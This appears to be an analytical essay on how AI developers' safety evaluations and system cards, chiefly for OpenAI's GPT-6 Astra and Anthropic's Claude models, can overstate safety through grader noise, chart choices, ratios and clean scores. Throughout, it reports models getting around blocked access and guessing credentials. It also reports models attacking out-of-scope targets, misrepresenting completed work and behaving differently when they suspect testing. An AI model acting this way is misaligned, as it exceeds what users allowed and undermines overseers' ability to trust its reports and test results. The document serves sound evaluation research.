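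Missed cases could instead make the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's cases but only 40 percent of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. Nothing in the card suggests a difference that large, but OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's catch rate on these tasks.

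### Noise ceilings and agreement rates

If the autograder wrongly fails a fraction f of good responses, a model that never fails still scores only 100 percent minus f. Once models reach this noise ceiling, they can score higher only by learning what the autograder rewards. One of OpenAI's tests in the 2025 exchange had such a ceiling built in. It checked whether models followed a developer's instructions. In one conversation, the instruction was to speak only in poems while a user described what looked like a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. OpenAI considers this the right behaviour, but the test counted it as a failure.

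OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching its noise ceiling, though GPT-6 Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100. Its evidence is that gains on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench have. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the remaining 42 points are noise.

The adjustment for answer length shows how much marking can affect the results at this stage. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI sensibly subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Astra comes first of five models with the adjustment but third without it, scoring 56.9 behind GPT-5.6 Terra at 58.7 and GPT-5.5 at 58.4.

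Disagreement between people sets another limit. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people rated the severity of harmful content in 80 examples on a five-point scale. For the models' reasoning, pairs of people gave exactly the same rating 81 percent of the time, while people and autograders matched 85 percent of the time. People would probably agree much more often on blatant requests, or if they only had to choose between safe and unsafe. But where people disagree, they have no agreed true failure rate to check the autograder against.

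Developers rarely publish comparable figures. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives no rate of agreement between graders and people for its tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks or health questions. Anthropic gives none in the Claude Fable 5.1 card for its harmful-request tests or its behavioural audit. OpenAI did report 92 percent accuracy for its deception grader in the o1 card, but overall accuracy doesn't separate s from f. A grader that was right on 92 percent of honest answers and 92 percent of deceptive ones would flag 8 percent of answers from a model that never deceived anyone.

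### What a pass can contain

Anthropic's harmless response rate and OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests both depend on whether an answer helps with the harm, so even when the grader is right, a model that passes may have refused, given a safe and useful answer, been evasive, or tried to help but done it too badly to be of any use.

A refusal suggests that the model recognised a problem with the request, although it could also come from a model that refuses too much. A safe answer, such as Opus 4's advice to the landlord, is better evidence of judgement because the model separated the acceptable part of the request from the rest. An evasive answer is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the danger and avoided it, or it may have misunderstood the question.

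A model that attempts a harmful task but lacks the skill to complete it passes the safety test only until its skills improve. In the 2025 exchange, the Claude models resisted some harmful requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Guarani. OpenAI judged that the models hadn't understood the requests. A successor with better Guarani might comply, and its safety score would fall even though it was no more willing to help with harm.

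A model can also fail through incompetence. In a test where Opus 4 had to keep a password secret, it recognised the attack and worked out that it should return an empty reply. It then explained this decision to the user and quoted the password while doing so. The autograder was right to fail it, but a reader would learn more about the model's intentions from its reasoning than from the mark.

Some tests are designed to rule out incompetence as an explanation for a pass. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut about as difficult as the easier problems in the same collection. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. Astra is the stronger hacker and almost certainly could have attacked the shortcut, so its pass is evidence of restraint, at least in that test.

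### Marking by the developer's own models

Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge in the behavioural audit of its successor, Mythos 5.1. A model may be lenient towards its own family, so Anthropic tests for this by giving a model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and telling it either that Claude wrote them or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 marked the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly.

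Mythos 5.1's bias is small, and it didn't judge its own audit. The bias would matter more if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge a later model. If it were equally lenient towards every Claude model, comparisons between them wouldn't be affected, but they would be favoured over another company's models. A shift of 0.1 is more than twice the effect of the 20 terrible sessions in the earlier example.

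Shared blind spots are probably a bigger concern. If two generations of a model learned from similar data and policies, the older one may miss the same problems that the newer one causes. Anthropic's test can't detect this because the judge would miss the problem no matter who it was told wrote the response. In the formula, s would be low for the failures that the developer's training missed.

A grader from another company may not share those blind spots, but it has its own faults, as the Claude models' results on OpenAI's test showed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several safety graders and found that their verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, even between graders of the same style, so it reports its results under more than one grader.

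## How can a chart or summary make a model look safer than its data?

About half an hour into its GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of how often its models deceived users. For coding tasks, the labels gave a deception rate of 50.0 percent for GPT-5 and 47.4 percent for the older o3, but the data-visualisation site FlowingData pointed out that GPT-5's bar was shorter. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* put o3's bar at roughly three times the height of GPT-5's. The bars therefore made GPT-5 look much less deceptive than o3, even though its labelled rate was slightly higher.

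OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5 percent, about a third of o3's, and PC Gamer notes that the bars had already shown this. OpenAI drew the bars before anyone complained, so the match is good evidence that someone typed the wrong label. The error is also unlikely to have been an attempt to mislead, because it made GPT-5 look worse than o3.

Another chart in the same video, showing scores on the coding test SWE-bench, did favour GPT-5. The bar for one of GPT-5's scores, 52.8 percent, was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1 percent, which was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8 percent. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that "we screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight" and that the company had also got numbers wrong on another slide. The company's official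 account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". Altman's explanation fits both charts, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the errors were deliberate. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* notes that OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post but left the originals in the video.

Viewers caught these mistakes quickly because the bars and labels disagreed. A misleading chart is much harder to notice when every number in it is accurate. The corrected SWE-bench chart is a mild example. OpenAI added a note that GPT-5's best score, 74.9 percent, covered 477 of the test's 500 tasks. GPT-5 passed about 357 tasks, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.4 percent, if it failed the missing 23, to 76.0 percent, if it passed them. The missing tasks could therefore have reversed its 0.4-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which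 had scored 74.5 percent. PC Gamer relays suspicions that OpenAI dropped inconvenient tasks but offers no evidence for them.

### Axes, bold type and best settings

When scores are near 100 percent, the choice of axis can affect how safe a model looks more than the result does. For example, OpenAI reported that resistance to hidden malicious instructions rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Here are three accurate ways to draw that increase.

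| What the bars show | Older model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's bar compared with the older one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks withstood, axis from 0 | 96.23 | 99.79 | 1.04 times as tall |
| Attacks withstood, axis from 95 | 1.23 above the base | 4.79 above the base | 3.9 times as tall |
| Successful attacks, axis from 0 | 3.77 | 0.21 | one-eighteenth as tall |

Starting the axis at zero, as is usually advised, hides a real and large improvement here, and would hide an equally large decline. For near-perfect scores, a chart of failures that also starts at zero is better because readers care about the failures.

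Anthropic's behavioural audit uses a judge model to score thousands of simulated sessions for bad behaviour. The scores run up to 10, but the chart axes often stop lower, as Anthropic notes in the captions. Suppose two models average 1.2 and 1.4 on a scale that starts at 1. On an axis that runs to 10, their bars fill about 2 and 4 percent of the height, and most people would see no difference. If the axis stops at 2, the bars fill 20 and 40 percent.

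This cut enlarges every difference, including the ones where Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't particularly flatter the newest model. The full axis would arguably be more flattering, because every model would look almost perfectly behaved. Anthropic also draws confidence intervals on the bars, so readers can check whether an enlarged difference is more than noise. The remaining risk is that readers compare bar heights across charts whose axes stop at different points.

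Bold type in a table can mislead in much the same way. Anthropic prints the best score in each column of its prompt-injection tables in bold and says that the bolding ignores the margin of error. In the test on simulated computers, attackers succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07 percent) on Claude Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 (0.18 percent) on Opus 5 with extended thinking. If the models were equally robust and attempts were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 45 percent of the time. Anthropic says in the text that the difference isn't distinguishable from noise, but a reader who only skims the table for bold numbers will miss that.

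A developer can also report the best result from several settings. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Effort is how long the model reasons before it answers. If a model's true score is 80 at each of five effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the highest of the five will average about 81.2. If the developer reports a single run for the older model, the new one will appear more than a point better on average, even if the two are equally good. That difference is trivial when scores are 20 points apart, but not when they are all between 98 and 100. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that developers can re-run tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so helps their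 marketing. They also complained that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Ratios without a base, and the choice of opponent

In one test for the Astra card, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty and counted how often their final message misrepresented the work, for example by reporting a check they had never run. In the text, OpenAI reports only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, exceeds Astra's "by 4x". For a second test, in which the search tool is broken and the model should admit it, the figure is 10x. The actual rates appear only in the charts, so someone reading the text alone can't tell whether Astra misrepresented its work in 10 percent of cases or 0.1 percent.

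A ratio between two models' failure rates doesn't show how often either model fails. OpenAI gives both rates for another test in the same part of the card. When something in a simulated workplace blocked the task, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Sol's rate is 3.4 times Astra's, close to the 4x in the coding test, but the percentages also show that Astra, the new model, still ignores the point of the restriction in almost one run in five. OpenAI adds that most of these situations have low stakes.

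Ratios also depend on how the older model behaved. Sol is the natural comparison for Astra because people will be switching from it, but it was fairly easy to beat in this area. OpenAI reported in its earlier GPT-5.6 card that those models had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. If a bad behaviour goes from 2 percent to 4 percent in one release and back to 2 percent in the next, the developer can truthfully announce that the newest model does it half as often, although nothing has improved since the model before last. The drops from Sol to Astra are large enough that Astra may well be better than GPT-5.5 too, but a comparison with Sol can't establish that.

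The choice of configuration also changes the ratio. In its test of simulated office work, OpenAI ran both models with and without its policy on asking the user for confirmation. OpenAI says the version with the policy is the default for users.

| Share of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| Any unintended outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
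| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.7 |

A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites a gap of two to three times between the models in these environments. That is correct for the default setting, but without the policy the gap is about twice as large. The post's main complaint is that the most striking results come from a different kind of test. OpenAI's launch post used the hacking test with the planted shortcut, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. (The card gives 55.4 percent for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, so the launch post didn't use the most dramatic number available.) OpenAI built that test after earlier models misbehaved severely on very hard hacking problems. As with the prompt sets made from older models' failures,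 the test targets a known weakness of the older model. The result is real, but the 2.7 figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how much safer Astra will be with email and purchases.

Anthropic made a similar choice in its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The system card's summary makes the same comparison but adds that Mythos 5 is "slightly behind Mythos Preview" and better than every other earlier Claude model. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable baseline for the public, since Mythos Preview wasn't generally available, but the sentence in the launch post omits the unfavourable comparison.

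### "Roughly half as many flags"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary for the Astra launch, says in its third point that the new model is better aligned than Sol. It cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour. The page doesn't give the number of flags or the rate. The card does give full counts for this result, though not for the coding-deception result.

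This is the replay of staff coding tasks described earlier, in which a monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models write a new final turn, while a language model simulated the responses of any tools they used. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Both models faced the same 54,218 tasks, so the result can't be explained by differences in the tasks they received, whereas a result from monitoring real use could be.

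| Way of putting the result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at grade 3 or higher | 73 | 34 |
| Share of tasks flagged | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Share of tasks not flagged | 99.865% | 99.937% |
| Tasks per flag | 743 | 1,595 |

"Half as many" suggests a big change, but most readers who saw 99.865 and 99.937 percent would conclude that the models are the same. Both descriptions are accurate, and which is more useful depends on how many tasks the model runs. A company running 1,000 similar tasks a day would go from about nine flags a week with Sol to about four with Astra. A person running one task a day would wait about two years for a flag with Sol and more than four years with Astra.

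The large number of tasks also makes the ratio look more precise than it is. The comparison rests on 107 flags, not on 54,000 results. To put an interval on a ratio of two small counts, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21.

The observed ratio is 34/73, or 0.47. Moving 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale multiplies or divides the ratio by 1.50, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 0.70. Astra's true reduction could be as small as 30 percent or as large as 69 percent. "Roughly half" fairly describes the middle of that range, and if the monitor was equally good at catching both models, the data rule out no improvement. In absolute terms, the reduction is between about 3 and 11 flags per 10,000 tasks.

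This calculation treats the two sets of flags as independent. If both models were flagged on some of the same tasks, the interval would be narrower. With 15 such tasks, it would run from 0.33 to 0.66. Related tasks from the same project would widen it. OpenAI does not publish the overlap or the number of projects.

The overview also leaves out two less flattering results from the same simulation. Minor flags, at grades 1 and 2, fell from 19.46 percent of tasks to 13.62 percent with Astra. That is only a 30 percent reduction, though it amounts to over 3,000 fewer flagged tasks. OpenAI also says that flags for searching for login credentials became more frequent, but doesn't give a number in the text. In one grade 3 case that OpenAI describes, someone asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

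OpenAI says in both the overview and the card's own summary that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, described earlier, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. Neither summary mentions this result. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the claim compares Astra with Sol and the card gives no result for Sol on that test. But a reader of either summary would probably guess a rate much lower than 12 percent.

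The LessWrong review *GPT-6 Astra* goes further and rejects any claim about a model's alignment that rests on counts from mundane tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes it. This objection seems too strong for the narrow claim that Astra will cause fewer serious problems in everyday coding, which the simulation supports fairly well. The objection applies better to the words "better aligned". The overview also includes bad news, since one of its seven points is that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor than Sol's.

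### Regressions beneath a reassuring headline

Many people read only the first sentence of a summary, so if it is reassuring, they can miss worse results reported below it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and lists three: in tests by the UK institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research; it was less well protected against prompt injection; and it handled self-harm risks worse.

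The complaint about self-harm is the easiest to check. In the card's summary, Anthropic opens the paragraph on harmful requests by saying the new models "perform similarly to our previous models". Two sentences later it mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm, which it says the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with. So Anthropic disclosed the regression on the first page of text but didn't give its size. These are the shares of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

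| Model | Bare interface | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered |

Mythos 5 scored 16 points below Mythos Preview, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so it could be chance. The 20-point gap to the older Sonnet 4.6 is larger than its margin of about 17 points, though the true margin is wider if conversations from the same test case tend to turn out alike. Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. On claude.ai, however, Fable 5 had the best score of any model. "Perform similarly" therefore describes neither column well, and Simula is right about the model itself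 but wrong about what most of the public would have encountered.

On prompt injection, the summary is more favourable to the new model than Simula is. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, which means it did worse than one of them. Anthropic then highlights the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Both results are relevant, and a fair summary would describe them as mixed.

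The sevenfold increase in compromised safety research is the most serious of the three claims, and Anthropic's summary omits it. But Simula's published summary gives only the ratio, without the underlying rates. A rise from 1 to 7 percent would be alarming in a model that Anthropic uses for its own research, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent would matter less and, with few trials, might be noise. Critics and developers are both tempted to report results this way because "seven times more likely" is more striking than two small percentages.

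Simula found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

Anthropic wrote its next summary for a model of this class differently. In September, it opened the corresponding paragraph on Claude Mythos 5.1 by calling the results "mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5". It then said that the model answered harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models, was a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and was less honest under pressure. Someone skimming the paragraph would get the direction of each change right.

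Developers tend to give ratios for improvements but use vaguer words for regressions. Through the bare interface, the new model's failure rate on harmful requests was 5.33 percent, compared with 2.91 percent for Mythos 5. The summary describes this 1.8-fold increase as failing "somewhat more often". When OpenAI's flags fell by a factor of 2.1, OpenAI told readers that they had halved.

The September summary also gives a low figure for one kind of behaviour and omits a much higher one from a related test. It reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. Later in the document, Anthropic describes a test in which models had to complete a task on a simulated computer but reached a login screen without a password. All its production models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or otherwise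 obtain credentials in 100 percent of runs. In around 20 percent, Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic to get past the restriction. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training tasks that had accidentally rewarded it, and removed them from future training. The results are compatible, because the summary's figure comes from ordinary work and the test was designed to provoke the behaviour, but both concern how the model responds when its access is blocked. The list of key findings at the start of the alignment section mentions the faulty training tasks but not the percentages.

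### A review by the previous model

Anthropic has an unusual check on this kind of selection. Before publishing the September card, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal Slack channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns, and printed the answer in the card.

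Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its three reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had grouped the incident in which the model read files outside a partner's sandbox with two similar observations, which the card covers only in aggregate. The draft didn't mention a borderline audit result on sensitive content. Its list of the audit's blind spots also left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

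Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and answered each point. Outside partners had made the two other observations, so Anthropic needed their permission to describe them, and it considered both less concerning than the incident it reported. It regards the gap in coverage as a limit of all behavioural testing. It had omitted the audit result because the result was within noise.

The last answer is reasonable for a single result, since nobody can list every fluctuation across several dozen audit dimensions. But it is fair only if a developer also leaves out the fluctuations that favour its model. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that performance in child safety conversations had "improved relative to Mythos Preview, though within the margin of error". In the September summary, it reported an unfavourable change, a factual accuracy score that was slightly lower, within error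 bars. Two examples don't establish a bias in either direction, but they show that Anthropic has no fixed rule against reporting noise.

The review is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be. Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided to publish the result, and a model trained by the company may reflect the company's view of what is important. The review also covered only the alignment section, not the executive summary, which omits the 100 percent figure for credential-seeking. Still, the reviewer had access to internal discussions that no outsider has seen, and its objections were specific enough that Anthropic had to disclose two observations readers would not otherwise have known about.

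## What does a near-perfect score say about how a model will behave elsewhere?

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited the hacking test in which Astra never attacked the planted shortcut. Most customers will never give the model a hacking problem, so the result matters to them only if it reflects a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including untested ones.

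Readers can conclude from a test with no failures that the model is disposed to avoid the behavior only if they assume that the test resembles the situations people worry about, that the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, and that training changed the tendency itself instead of fixing only the tested cases. A bigger test doesn't support any of these assumptions. Thirty thousand clean runs would put the failure rate below one in 10,000, but only for further runs of the same test.

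A model that never deletes a colleague's files in a simulated office would score 100 percent, but it might still behave badly elsewhere. It might delete the files through a tool that the simulation lacked. It might have been careful because it recognized the simulation. Or its developer might have trained it on so many file-deletion scenarios that it leaves files alone but is as careless with money as before.

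### A hundred clean runs and three hypotheses

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a clean result should change their mind. They list the possible explanations for the result and give each a starting probability. They then multiply each probability by the chance that its explanation would produce the observed result, and rescale the products to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a model passes all 100 trials. It may behave safely everywhere, fail 5 percent of the time everywhere, or behave safely in anything that looks like a test and fail 5 percent of the time elsewhere. The starting probabilities below are invented and reflect a reader who expects most models to have ordinary flaws.

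| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of 100 clean trials | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everywhere | 30% | 100% | 74.3% |
| Fails 5% of the time everywhere | 60% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Sound only in apparent tests | 10% | 100% | 24.8% |

A model that fails 5 percent of the time would pass 100 independent trials in a row with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, so the clean run almost rules out that failure rate. Under the other two hypotheses, a clean run is certain, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 after the test and would stay there after another million clean trials.

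The probability that the model behaves well only in tests has therefore risen from 10 to 25 percent, even though nothing went wrong. Some critics of the Astra card made a similar point less formally. They were more alarmed by a drop from 55 percent to exactly zero than they would have been by a drop to 20 percent, because a model that has learned when it would be caught would also score zero.

The critics are right that a perfect score makes the third hypothesis more likely. But the same score more than doubled the probability that the model is sound, and it lowered the expected failure rate outside tests from 3.5 to about 1.3 percent. With these starting numbers, more trials can't bring that rate below 1.25 percent. A reader who started by giving the third hypothesis one chance in a thousand would end at about three in a thousand and could reasonably ignore it. So the disagreement is mostly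 about how plausible that hypothesis was before the test, which the clean runs can't settle.

### Astra's zeros

Before Astra's release, AI agents working on very hard hacking exercises broke into another company's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then built the test in the launch post from the hardest exercises in the same collection and planted the shortcut in a neighbouring system. Astra never attacked that target, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs, so it hadn't given up on every exercise.

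OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test or to reproduce the incident. Its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks, and the test checks whether the model also avoids them here. If this account is right, Astra's zero is some evidence of a broader tendency to avoid such behaviour. Outsiders can't check how similar those other tasks were to the test.

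OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and workplace warnings, described earlier, only after it finished training Astra. Another test gave the model a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information, and a browsing task with no internet connection. The table puts these results beside two from the UK's AI Security Institute, which counted attacks on out-of-scope targets in a separate simulation. All these results concern whether a model stays within its limits.

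| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% | not stated |
| Attempts to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% | not stated |
| Improper instructions followed from the message board | 52% | 0% | not stated |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% | not stated |
| Out-of-scope attacks, rules silent on internet access | not in the card | 12% | 60 of 499 |
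| Out-of-scope attacks, access ruled out more explicitly | not in the card | 0.4% | 2 of 500 |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs for its own tests in the text, but another figure in the card suggests a minimum for the planted-target test. OpenAI writes that Astra "arguably" tried to contact other agents in 0.2 percent of cases on that test. One case in fewer than 400 would have rounded to 0.3 percent or more, so there were probably at least 400 runs. With no attacks in 400 independent runs, the failure rate on such exercises could still be about 0.7 percent. OpenAI also points out that all the runs involved just two planted services. Many more runs against those two would still reveal little about how Astra treats other systems, such as a customer's payroll system.

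The smaller GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in September, shows that a zero on one test can be a poor guide to behavior on others. It never attacked the planted target and never tried to get around a blocked command, which put it level with Astra on those two results. But it followed the message board's improper instructions in 11 percent of the samples where it found the board, and it was only modestly better than its predecessor at respecting warnings.

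Small changes to a test can also change the result. When OpenAI ran "slightly updated" versions for an appendix published on September 22, the older model's rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5 to 7.3 percent, and its rate of attacks on the planted target rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent. Astra's rates stayed at zero. Some of the change is probably due to chance, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much without knowing the number of runs.

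### What the revision of September 9 changed

OpenAI revised the card's alignment section six days after publishing the card. The section now states which tests OpenAI constructed after training and how the planted-target test relates to training. It also warns, both in general and for the planted-target test in particular, that a clean test result doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

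This statement is correct, and unusually direct for a developer describing its own best result. OpenAI asks readers to weigh the zeros together with Astra's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The summary at the top of the revised card refers to this discussion. The same point in OpenAI's one-page safety overview from the launch ends with the comparison of flags and omits the statement. Many people therefore saw the claim that Astra is better aligned without the qualification, and those who read the card in its first week will have missed it too.

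In the same revision, OpenAI reworked its section on metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI changed the heading to specify "verbalized" metagaming, because it can measure only what a model writes down in its reasoning. It also added examples of the reasoning and, to reduce confusion, removed a chart that compared metrics.

### The same tendency in another simulation

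The UK institute's result is the most important comparison for OpenAI's zeros because the situations look similar. In both, Astra faces a very hard hacking challenge and could get further by attacking something outside its assignment. It never attacked outside targets in OpenAI's test, but it did in 12 percent of the institute's runs when the rules didn't mention internet access.

The two tests also rank Astra differently against older models. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a post from September 28, AISI reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Someone who had seen only the planted-target test would have predicted the opposite. If Astra had a stable tendency to stay within scope, and it was stronger than in older models, Astra should have done better than them on both tests.

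Clearer instructions cut the rate of attacks from 12 to 0.4 percent without any change to the model. This is reassuring for customers who write careful instructions. But if the institute had used only the explicit instructions and stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no attacks, and could have reported a perfect score.

Perhaps Astra respects limits when someone has spelled them out and is less dependable when it has to infer them. The result for blocked commands fits this, and so does a test of dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra. In 49 episodes, OpenAI changed the rules partway through a task. The agent behaved properly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly, and the boundaries were somewhat ambiguous in the other four. Other results fit less well. Astra left the planted target alone although nobody had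 told it to, and it ignored 19 percent of the warnings, which are fairly explicit.

In a subset of the institute's runs that were more likely to provoke out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and still often went beyond it, so ignorance of the limits doesn't explain the institute's result either. According to the institute's findings in the card, Astra frequently asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

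The institute also found no sabotage in a separate test where Astra helped with safety research at a simulated AI company. It warns that both tests cover a narrow range of behaviour and could miss other problems. That caution applies to this clean result as well as to OpenAI's.

### When the model suspects a test

Astra often writes that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, the outside tester, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest level, the figure for Astra was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra showed high awareness of being tested.

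The Bayesian example can show when this conclusion is justified. It assumed that the model recognises every test, which is the worst case. Suppose instead that it recognises a share r of the trials and fails 5 percent of the time in the others. The chance of a clean run is then

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))^n.

A model that is sound only in apparent tests has an 8 percent chance of passing all 100 trials if it recognises half of them as tests. A clean run would then raise the odds that the model is sound everywhere, rather than only in apparent tests, from 3 to 1 to about 38 to 1. If it recognises 90 percent of the trials, a clean run of 100 would raise the odds only to about 5 to 1, but a clean run of 1,000 would raise them to about 450 to 1. More trials therefore help, as long as the model fails to recognise some of them.

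This calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise every test. Under that assumption, a model that recognises half of its tests would reveal its misbehaviour fairly soon, and Apollo's conclusion looks too pessimistic. But scenarios with an obvious opportunity to misbehave probably also look the most like tests. If a model recognises nearly all of those and misses only the scenarios without such an opportunity, the unrecognised half provides little evidence. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

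OpenAI says that tests with verbalized metagaming can be treated much like contaminated tests, whose items a model saw in training. It used an older model to read the reasoning in runs that passed and look for signs that thoughts about oversight had led to the good behaviour, but it acknowledges that this can't establish cause. On the planted-target test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the exercise was intentionally impossible. Sol also reasoned about whether someone had planted the target, yet it attacked the target in more than half of its runs, so suspicion alone evidently doesn't ensure good behaviour.

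A model can behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation, because damage there hurts nobody. Astra often considered that the UK institute's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

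A model can also be wrong about what is real, so one that is careless only when it believes nothing is at stake can still be dangerous. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had described real parts of their environment as simulated and then acted out of scope. During one of AISI's own routine hacking tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, behaviour it called "possible, sustained, and new". In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

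### Removing the test-aware runs

OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its staff, which offers a way to check how much evaluation awareness contributed to a result. These tasks look less like tests than the planted-target exercises do because they came from real work, but OpenAI still found signs of awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original conversations, which came from several models.

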